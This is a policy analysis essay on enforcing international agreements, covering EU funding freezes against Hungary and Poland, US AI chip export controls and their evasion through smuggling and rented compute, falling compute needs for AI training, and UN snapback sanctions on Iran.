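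In Verfassungsblog's *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (2026), the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele put the total frozen for Hungary at about 36 billion euros. They complain that the tools overlapped. For instance, both the enabling conditions and the milestones required independent judges, so the Commission could decide in December 2023 that Hungary had met the requirement under the enabling conditions while still withholding recovery money under the milestones.

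### The duty to keep paying

Article 5 of Regulation 2020/2092 is meant to protect the intended recipients of EU money when their government is penalized. Unless the Council decides otherwise, a government that loses EU money must still meet its obligations to final beneficiaries, including paying them. Unpaid beneficiaries can complain to the Commission, which must do its utmost to ensure that they get what the government owes them.

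The rule makes sense because of how cohesion money moves. The Commission commits a sum to a programme each year. The government chooses projects, signs grant agreements, pays the towns or universities and then claims the money back from the EU. If the EU suspends the programme after a town has signed an agreement for a 10-million-euro school, the government must pay the 10 million from its own budget, so the town still gets its school.

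This hardly worked in Hungary. *Orban’s defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains that the Council suspended 55% of the money for three programmes before they had started. No town had a signed agreement, so the government had no commitments to honour. A town that had hoped for a school lost it and had no claim against anyone.

Freezing 6.3 billion euros, or 55%, also left the government in control of the other 45%, about 5.2 billion, although the EU had acted because it did not trust the government with public contracts. Suppose towns run by the ruling party had expected 60 of every 100 euros and opposition towns 40. After the cut, the government has 45 left and can give it all to the ruling party's towns, which then lose a quarter of what they expected while opposition towns lose everything. CEPS reports evidence that Viktor Orbán's government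 did use its discretion against its opponents, notably the city of Budapest, which had an opposition mayor.

The duty is even weaker for the recovery fund. Its legal beneficiary is the state, which receives payment for reaching milestones, so a withheld instalment is not tied to any particular town or firm.

### Hungary from 2022 to 2026

The Council suspended the 6.3 billion euros in December 2022. Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026) lists the grounds as weak anti-corruption rules, conflicts of interest and systemic irregularities in public procurement. The Commission had proposed suspending 7.5 billion, but the Council lowered the figure because Hungary had begun some reforms. The Council also banned new EU grants to Hungary's "public interest trusts". Orbán's government had transferred most of the country's universities to these foundations, whose boards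 often included politicians.

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met the Charter's requirements on judges, which made about 10.2 billion euros of other cohesion money available. The European Parliament sued the Commission three months later.

A year after that release, Hungary sent Brussels a new law on conflicts of interest in the trusts. The Commission judged it insufficient and kept the 2022 measures, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*. Under the regulation, a suspended yearly sum lapses if the Council has not restored it within two years, so Hungary permanently lost the 2022 share, about 1 billion euros, at the end of 2024. The deadline for the 2023 share came a year later. These deadlines probably explain why only 4.2 of the 6.3 billion euros remained to release in 2026.

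In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán, who had governed for 16 years. On 29 May Magyar and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a deal to unlock 16.4 billion euros. *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels* (Zsiros, 2026) breaks this into 10 billion from the recovery fund, the 4.2 billion, and 2.2 billion of other cohesion money. The total is roughly 7 or 8% of Hungary's annual output. In return Hungary had to complete 27 "super-milestones", including joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, tightening procurement rules and phasing out the trusts.

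Hungary told the Commission on 9 September that it had dealt with the problems behind the 2022 suspension. Two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the suspension, and the Council agreed on 13 October. By then the government had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the recovery money. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) cites sources who expected only a "minimal" deduction for the unmet condition. The recovery fund must make its last payments by 31 December 2026.

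Some funds remained unavailable to Hungary. Lobina and Martínez (2026) report that about 700 million euros of cohesion funds depended on restoring LGBTQI+ rights. After a visit to Budapest in October, Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, said that Hungary was still ignoring the Court's rulings on those rights and on asylum.

### The lawsuit over the 2023 release

The Parliament's case against the release of 10.2 billion euros to Hungary is about whether the Commission ended a penalty too early. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed that it annul the Commission's decision. According to the Court's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she reasoned that once the Commission has set specific conditions, it may not pay until the government has met all of them, and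 that a reform counts only when it is in force and being applied. In her view, the Commission had cleared Hungary before that point and had not properly assessed the independence of the supreme court or appointments to the constitutional court. It had also not explained why it departed from its own conditions, which she thought it should have done for EU citizens as well as for Hungary.

Her opinion does not bind the judges. In August 2026, eucrim's *Case C-225/24* listed the application and the opinion but no judgment. If the Court agrees with her, the Commission will have to reconsider its decision to release money that Hungary has had almost three years to spend. Hungary's new government has since changed many of the laws in question, so a ruling would matter most as a precedent for other countries.

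### Students, towns and teachers

People at the 21 universities that belonged to trusts had the clearest grievance. The Council's ban stopped these universities from signing new contracts under Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges, and Horizon Europe, which pays for research. Xinhua reports that the programmes could resume in spring 2027. A student who began a three-year degree in September 2024 will be in their last term by then.

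The EU had a sound reason for the ban, since politicians on a university's board could influence who received EU grants, but the students had not appointed the boards. CEPS considers the ban justified but badly explained, and thinks it weakened public support for the EU's measures. It also doubts that the universities could have resisted the change to trusts, because they depended on state funding. Orbán's government later launched its own exchange scheme, Pannónia, so Hungarian taxpayers covered part of the loss, much as Russians paid to shield listed firms.

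Six of the universities sued. They argued that the Council had suspended 55% of the money for the three programmes but 100% of new money for the trusts, and that this violated the regulation's proportionality requirement. The EU's General Court heard the cases in September 2025 and had not ruled by late May 2026. Morijn and Scheppele take the complaint seriously. In 2022, they and a colleague had argued that freezing everything would be easier to defend in court because nobody could then complain of unequal treatment. That may be legally correct, but a total freeze would have removed the 45% of funds that some towns still received.

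Teachers also had to wait, because the Orbán government had said it would raise their pay when EU money arrived. It raised salaries by about a third in January 2024, weeks after the Commission released the 10.2 billion. It could have raised their pay earlier from its own budget, though that would have left less for other spending. By making teachers wait, it gave a large and sympathetic group a reason to blame Brussels.

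Firms' losses are harder to measure. The three programmes covered transport, energy and the environment, and regional development, so the suspension took work away from builders and engineers. It affected both companies that had won rigged tenders and honest rivals that had lost to them.

### Poland

Poland's dispute with the EU centred on a new Disciplinary Chamber of its Supreme Court, which could punish judges for their rulings. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay 1 million euros a day until it suspended the chamber. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU payments. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another body, which critics considered only a partial improvement. The Court halved the daily fine in April 2023 and ended it that June, after the total had passed 500 million euros.

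A penalty of a million euros a day comes to only about 0.05 percent of Polish output over a year. The EU withheld far more through the recovery fund and the enabling conditions, but Poland's nationalist government still did not meet the conditions on judges. That government lost its majority in October 2023. In February 2024 the Commission unblocked up to 137 billion euros for Poland under its new prime minister, Donald Tusk, based on a reform plan.

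The reforms then stalled because Poland's president vetoed them. In Verfassungsblog, Morijn and Scheppele argue that the EU gave up its leverage "with nothing to show for it". This is a little harsh, since Poland did join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, but very little of the judicial legislation became law.

### Did the money change anything?

While Orbán and Poland's nationalists were in office, the freezes won limited concessions. Hungary created an Integrity Authority to oversee EU spending and passed a law on the courts in 2023. Poland replaced the disputed disciplinary chamber of its Supreme Court. Both governments mostly met the demands formally while keeping the powers that the demands were meant to curb.

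The larger claim is that frozen money helped to remove these governments. Morijn and Scheppele call conditionality influential in both elections. Magyar campaigned on a promise to bring the money home, which suggests he thought voters cared about it. The sums were also large enough for voters to notice. Spread evenly over four years, the 18 billion euros that CEPS counted as withheld from Hungary in April 2026 would have come to about 4.5 billion a year, or some 2% of the country's output.

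But Hungarians had many other reasons to want a change. Prices rose by more than 17% in 2023, the most in the EU, and the economy then barely grew. Magyar became famous in February 2024, when Hungary's president resigned for pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. In Poland, inflation was also high, and a near-total ban on abortion had set off huge protests. Voters turned against governments in many countries in those years, most of them not in dispute with the EU. Withheld EU money was probably one cause of Hungary's weak growth, so the explanations overlap.

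Researchers could compare how far votes shifted in towns that lost planned EU projects and in similar towns that did not. This would miss any effect on the whole country, as the Venezuelan comparison did. Post-election surveys that asked people to rank the reasons for their vote would also help. Until somebody does this research, it is fair to conclude that frozen funds gave the opposition a good argument, but nobody knows how many votes it changed.

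Making EU funds conditional on reform had its clearest effect after the two countries changed governments. Hungary received its money only after passing the required laws, and it passed more than 100 amendments within months. Poland was promised its money first and enacted little of its judicial reform. The comparison favours withholding payment until the laws pass, though Hungary's Magyar had a two-thirds majority in parliament and Poland's Tusk faced a hostile president with a veto.

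Even a willing government resists some demands. In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus 1 million a day, for disobeying a ruling on asylum seekers. According to *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (Freund, 2026), Hungary still had not implemented the ruling in October 2026. If the daily fine ran throughout, the total had passed 1 billion euros by then. Strict border policy is popular in Hungary, and neither government thought ending the fine was worth changing the policy.

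### Was it a bargain?

The Commission released the 10.2 billion euros the day before a summit at which EU leaders were to decide on accession talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to block the talks, but at the summit he left the room and the other leaders agreed to open them. Freund (2026), in *EU Advocate General*, gives this sequence as the reason the Parliament suspected that the money was traded for Orbán's cooperation. Morijn and Scheppele are certain it was, but concede that the trade was politically understandable.

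Ćapeta found too little evidence that the Commission had misused its powers in this way, as eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes. This does not rule out misuse. The Commission never published the decision and, on her account, never explained why it accepted unfinished reforms, so outsiders had little information with which to test the suspicion raised by the date. Critics on the right draw a different lesson. The European Conservative's *Luxembourg Court Weighs Battle Over Hungarian Funds* argues that the lawsuit exposes a "two-faced" policy, applied by political criteria.

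Later decisions did not entirely dispel the charge. Tusk, Magyar and von der Leyen belong to the same European party family, and Tusk's and Magyar's governments each obtained a deal within weeks or months of taking office. Magyar denied that the 2026 deal had any link to Ukraine's accession talks. Freund welcomed Magyar's reforms but wished the Commission had waited to see them work in practice. The recovery fund's deadline left little time to wait, because Hungary's new government took office in May and had to meet the milestones by 31 August or lose the money.

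The evidence for a trade in 2023 is circumstantial but fairly strong. The 2026 releases look more like haste than a trade, and they followed real changes in the law.

### Paying beneficiaries directly

Budapest's mayor, Karácsony, has argued that freezes hurt the cities and civic groups the EU wants to protect. To avoid this, the Commission could pay towns, universities and charities directly when it suspends a government's funds. It already pays Horizon research grants this way.

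CEPS doubts that sparing beneficiaries would work well, arguing that if they lose nothing, they will not press their government to change. Innocent recipients are also hard to separate from complicit ones in a country where the government controls most money, because mayors, firms and rectors all need fairly good relations with the state.

Direct payment from Brussels would still put pressure on a government that hands out EU money to its supporters. Losing control of the money may hurt such a government almost as much as losing the money, even if every euro still reaches the country. Administration is a more serious obstacle than reduced pressure. Cohesion policy relies on national officials to choose and audit thousands of projects, and the Commission would need to build much of that capacity for each country it penalised. Direct payment therefore suits research grants and cities with competent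 finance offices better than village roads.

Under the Commission's draft budget rules for 2028–34, a country would instead lose suspended money after a year, and the money could go to other EU programmes, such as those supporting democracy and civil society. CEPS likes the idea but wants to allow two or three years where reform takes that long, give the Council and the Parliament a say in where the money goes, and reserve the money for the country concerned. The last change seems the most important. Under the present two-year limit, Magyar's government has apparently lost about 2 billion euros because of its predecessor. A one-year limit would have raised that to roughly 3 billion, and Hungarians who had voted for reform would have borne the loss.

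### What an AI agreement could copy

An AI agreement has no common budget from which to withhold anything. Members would first have to create a large one, as a fund or a pool of computing time. The EU could press Hungary because the transfers were worth several percent of Hungary's output. It would have much less leverage over Germany, which pays in more than it gets back. A pool of AI benefits would likewise put pressure on the countries that draw on it, but hardly any on those that supply it.

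Members of an AI agreement can easily avoid the failure of Article 5 if they plan for it. Hungarian towns had no protection because they had no contracts. An AI agreement could have hospitals and universities sign for computing time directly with a monitored data centre abroad, from the first day of membership. If the state later broke the rules, the data centre would close the ministry's account but keep serving the hospitals and universities, and the government would have no computing time left to give its friends. The contracts should be in the beneficiaries' own names, because an accused government's promise to look after them is worth little.

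The EU's court heard complaints from penalised institutions, such as the six universities, and from the European Parliament, which argued that a penalty had ended too soon. An AI agreement would need another body to do this, and would probably have no parliament. A standing panel of arbitrators could hear complaints from penalised institutions and from other members, provided that the council had to publish its reasons. Ćapeta's test for release would also suit an AI agreement. A law against secret training runs is only a promise, so a state that passes one should regain its benefits when inspectors have counted the chips.

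The biggest problem with using this process to enforce AI agreements is that it is slow. The Commission opened its case against Hungary in April 2022, the Council acted that December, and the last measures under the regulation ended nearly four years later. Conditions on funding could press a state to meet duties that continue for years, such as funding its AI regulator or admitting inspectors. But like the Montreal procedure, the process is far too slow for a training run that takes days.

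An AI council would also invite the trade that people suspect Orbán of making, because a penalised member that can block other business could offer to stop blocking it in return for an end to the penalty. The drafters could make this trade harder by tying the end of a suspension to an inspectors' finding, which the council could overturn only by a large majority. The penalised state would then have to comply or bargain with many governments at once.

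## How well chip controls bind and who bears their cost

American controls on AI chips are the nearest real test of chip denial, though they stem from rivalry with China and don't punish a treaty breach. The United States introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's military use of AI and protect the American lead. Because China could not end the controls by admitting inspectors or deleting a model, they are poor evidence on whether denial changes a government's conduct. They are much better evidence on how much computing power a determined buyer can still get, and on who else is harmed when the supplier refuses to sell.

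### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the strongest AI chips or the machines that make them, and officials would normally refuse one. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek reported training the base model of R1 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until the US government tightened the rules in late 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) says the new rules kept the China-wide licence requirement and extended it to more chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed, to stay under the new limits.

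In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Close allies could buy freely, but most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. BIS, the export control bureau, gave exporters 120 days to comply. Just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. It reversed course in July, saying it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the far stronger H200 in return for 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments to China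 at half of what the seller ships to American customers and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

Later in 2026 the government tightened the rules again. On 31 May it clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if it is based elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). The November rule on data centres abroad followed, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

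Without a licence, a data centre may give Chinese firms at most 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap is about 760 H100s, which at full speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a firm that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers would apparently stay within it.

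### How much computing power China still gets

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, or 5.5% of the world's total, while China produces about a sixth of the world's economic output. China's real share of chips is probably higher, because some of the 3.4 million chips with small or unknown owners may be in China, and a count by owner misses chips that Chinese firms rent.

The shortage seems to matter to the firms. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip ban was a bigger problem for his company than money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's.

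Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Even the lowest figure is ten times the 1,000 H100s needed to break the MIRI draft's limit. A rich country that wants a few thousand chips can almost certainly get them.

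Renting chips was easier still, and until November it was mostly legal. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives, then used about 300 rented servers to train models. A typical server holds eight chips, so they had perhaps 2,400 chips, three times the new limit. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) would now require a licence for that data centre. Centres that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to tell how many centres will comply, or how many customers will return under other names.

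Chinese chip makers supply a growing share of the country's AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has roughly four-fifths of an H100's computing speed. Some of this growth came from evasion. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, TSMC made around two million processors for a Chinese client that turned out to be passing them to Huawei.

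Chinese factories still lack EUV machines and struggle to get enough high-bandwidth memory. The limits on machines and memory have probably worked better than those on finished chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell.

After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the chip, partly because of the suspicions about hidden functions and partly to help domestic makers. A supplier cannot gain leverage by withholding a product that the buyer's government would rather do without.

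### The gap between Chinese and American models

Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models on test scores, whereas they would have fallen further behind if denying China chips worked completely. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

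The gap is less clear when measured in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, and named export controls among the causes. A percentage gap can shrink even if the lag in months does not, because differences in scores narrow when all the models approach full marks on a test.

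Neither measure isolates the effect of chips. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese laboratories with using their computing power more efficiently. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese AI capability into a home-grown part and a part that depends on the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. If American laboratories slowed down, the second part would shrink, so today's gap is a bad guide to how fast China could advance alone.

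The controls have made computing power scarce and expensive in China and have probably delayed its laboratories by some months, but a Chinese firm has still trained a strong model. Chip controls used as a penalty could slow a violator and limit how many people its models can serve, but they would be a poor way to prevent a particular training run.

### When a violation needs fewer chips

Export controls work best if dangerous models need enormous amounts of computing power. Anthropic published figures on 4 December 2026 that weaken this assumption. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan credits much of the progress to better algorithms.

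If each of China's 1.12 million chips matched an H100 and ran at 40% of full speed, 5% of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 52 days. China would also need Anthropic's methods, which are secret. But methods leak, other laboratories rediscover them, and border controls cannot stop them from spreading.

Existing models can also improve without a large new training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. A state could do the same with a model that anyone can download. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for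 such further training, but a thousand H100s at full speed would exceed it in 28 hours.

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the size of training run or data centre below which the policy stops working. They divide hardware control into three tasks: monitoring declared data centres, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips, which is the first task to fail.

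*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates which imply that the computing power needed to train a given model halves every six to eight months, broadly in line with the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 20 to 27 months, so a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today might take 1,000 in about two years. The table combines this rate with what Koopmanschap and Barten say about the buildings.

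| When | H100s needed for the same model | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on a building of that size |
| In about two years | 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| In about four years | 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are already large enough to hold 1,000 H100s, which is too many for inspectors to search on suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go unnoticed if a government actively hides its chips.

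Refusing to supply new chips has no such breaking point in their analysis, because suppliers can track every chip from the factory whatever the limit is. This helps prevent violations if controls begin early. It is less useful as a penalty, since the violator may already own the thousand chips it needs.

Rules based on a fixed amount of computing power become outdated in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a hard limit, two of which prohibit only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Those two would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models, although both require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

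### Why chips still matter

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied by quoting McCandlish, who had claimed this only for "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have used more. McCandlish also stressed that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research and development, according to IT之家.

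The final training run is also only a small part of what a laboratory spends. If H100s run at 40% of full speed and cost two dollars an hour each, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 140 million dollars. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and runs that never become products.

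Experiments are where better algorithms come from, so a state without chips may fall behind even if each finished model is cheap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of progress depends on research labour and research computing power:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Halving a laboratory's research computing power would slow its progress by 27%, and removing 90% of it would slow progress by 65%, but these figures depend on guessed exponents for how progress scales with computing power. Tadepalli concludes that rules on research computing power deserve more support. Such rules could slow a state less if it copies other laboratories' published results, because it then needs fewer experiments of its own.

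The forecast of a thousand chips in two years could also be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help a lot in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. In his invented example, one method saves 10% of the work at 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% at 10²⁵. A violator with a thousand hidden chips would then gain less from published advances than the average rate suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is small at the scales companies measure, but a hidden cluster would work at a much smaller scale.

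### What the controls cost people in China

No published study appears to estimate how the chip controls have affected health or household incomes in China, as studies have done for Iraq, Venezuela and cuts in aid. The claim that chip denial spares civilians therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

There is fairly strong reason to think that chip controls would hurt a population much less than an oil embargo. If the controls keep a million H100-class chips a year out of China, and each would have produced services worth twice its price of 30,000 dollars, the country loses 30 billion dollars a year after subtracting the price of the chips, or about 21 dollars per person. Even several times that amount would be far smaller than the losses under an oil embargo, and it would fall on firms and their customers before it affected anyone's food or medicine.

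Chinese hospitals have also worked around the chip shortage by using DeepSeek's models, which are free and take few chips to run. Doctors writing in the medical journal JAMA in 2025 reported that at least 300 hospitals in China had begun to use them. The doctors worried that the hospitals were moving too fast, not that they lacked access.

Universities probably lose more. A professor who needs a few hundred chips for a climate model competes for them with companies that can pay more, and cannot easily turn to smugglers. The harm would be hard to count, because it would consist of unwritten papers and students who moved abroad or into industry. It would also grow over time, because countries are likely to use AI for more of their medicine, teaching and research.

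### What the controls cost sellers and bystanders

Chip controls cost the seller money immediately. Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars in one quarter after the H20 decision of April 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that suppliers affected by American export controls on Chinese firms, including controls on goods other than chips, lost about 130 billion dollars in stock market value. Sellers have lobbied against the chip controls throughout, and the revenue-sharing deals gave the US government a financial interest in relaxing them. An agreement that relies on chip denial is likely to face the same pressure in every country that makes chips.

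Third countries have less influence and may lose more relative to their size. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion to China is too high there. About 600 million people live in these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian rival or a Brazilian university has to wait for a licence.

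So far the damage is only forecast. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that tighter rules would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, especially in Malaysia but also in Thailand and Indonesia. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports his remarks and adds that Malaysia is considering its own law to supervise data centres and high-performance chips. If Malaysia passes the law and Washington accepts it as sufficient, the country could regain easier access to chips. Data centres employ few people once they are built, so few jobs may be lost, but builders, electricity companies and local governments had planned on the income.

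The rule's summary raises a larger danger, because BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, among other measures. Malaysia, for example, makes a large share of the world's rubber gloves. If Washington restricted imports from Malaysia because a data centre there had served a Chinese laboratory, it would hurt Malaysian factory workers and the hospitals that buy their gloves. The chip controls would then become the kind of broad sanction their supporters hoped to avoid, imposed on a country that was never the target.

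An AI agreement would face the same problem. A state cut off from chips will look for them in neighbouring countries, and the other members will be tempted to punish the neighbours. It would be better to offer those countries inspectors and customs software first, and to keep any penalty for diversion confined to chips.

### Carving out hospitals and universities

The simplest way to narrow the harm is to exempt small orders. The worldwide rule of January 2025 let buyers order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and the White House said this would cover most orders from universities and medical institutions. But 1,700 H100s running at full speed can perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. The exemption would therefore not suit a rule meant to prevent any large training run, though it suited one meant to keep the United States from falling behind a rival.

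Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each institution could safely be exempted for up to about 32 H100s, which would take a year at full speed to reach the limit. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, have enough memory to run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. A hospital could therefore run such a model for its doctors without a licence, while a physics department with larger needs would have to apply for one. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also requires monitoring only above the equivalent of 16 H100s.

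A government could still collect the chips of a hundred exempt hospitals and connect them. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods of training across slow connections are improving, which would make it easier to use the chips together even without moving them. Members would need the right to visit exempt institutions at short notice.

Larger civilian buyers need BIS to process their licence applications, and in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications there were stuck. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, but its summary mentions no such exemption for hospitals or universities. Most hospitals and universities will fall below the 760-chip limit for rented computing power, and the rest must rely on case-by-case review. An agreement that exempts shopping recommendations could also exempt cancer research.

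Location checks could make officials less nervous about approving these licences. A trusted server sends a coded question to a chip and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip licensed to a university in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in the same city within five thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in China. The check does not reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese laboratory could still rent it remotely. A chip that stops answering alerts the regulator, but it keeps working unless it also has a hardware lock.

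Under supervised cloud access, the hospital rents time in a monitored data centre instead of importing chips that might disappear. The provider checks the hospital's identity, and inspectors can ask to see what kind of work it runs. China, like many other countries, restricts the export of health records, so a hospital there could not lawfully send its patients' scans to a centre in Singapore. Members could put the monitored centre inside the penalised country, but only if its government admits the inspectors.

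### What would settle the dispute

The November rule creates a natural experiment, because some Chinese laboratories trained mainly on rented chips abroad and others on chips at home. If the first group falls behind the second after the February 2027 deadline, rented computing power mattered and the rule binds. If both continue as before, firms have found substitutes or evaded the rule. Researchers would need to know which laboratories rented chips and where, and BIS will learn some of this from licence applications. The American campaign against distillation complicates the test, since it began only two months earlier and affects some of the same firms.

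The best evidence on the falling need for chips would come from AI companies. Anthropic has disclosed an upper limit on the computing power used to train most of its models, but not a figure for each. If it and other companies told independent auditors how much computing power they used for every training run and for the research behind it, outsiders could work out whether progress depends on a few large runs or on thousands of small experiments. Davidson also wants companies to publish data on how well their new algorithms work at different scales. A direct test would be to give a skilled team a thousand chips and all published methods, and measure how far behind the frontier it is after a year.

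Harm to bystanders is the easiest of these to measure, but hardly anyone seems to be measuring it. Economists could compare investment in data centres, electricity demand and construction jobs in the five named countries with those in countries that the rule leaves out, such as the Philippines and Chile. Health researchers could ask a sample of Chinese hospitals and universities how much computing power they wanted, how much they got and what they gave up without the rest. They should start soon, because a survey that begins after the controls tighten further will have no baseline.

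## Whether powerful states can be penalised, and how penalties end

The United States can threaten import restrictions against a country whose data centres serve Chinese laboratories, but hardly any country could carry out the same threat against the United States. Yet an AI agreement would depend mostly on how the strongest states behave. It would also need a way to end penalties once a violator complied, and governments have often been worse at ending penalties than at starting them. The best evidence on both problems comes from UN sanctions, the chemical weapons treaty and the World Trade Organization (WTO).

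### Iran and the reversed veto

In 2015 the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators designed a procedure, which diplomats call snapback, that a veto could not block. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains that any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution continuing the relief, which any permanent member could veto. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

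France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025 that they were using snapback. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, five fewer than required, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The three governments' right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, and a deadline like this can hurry governments into imposing penalties.

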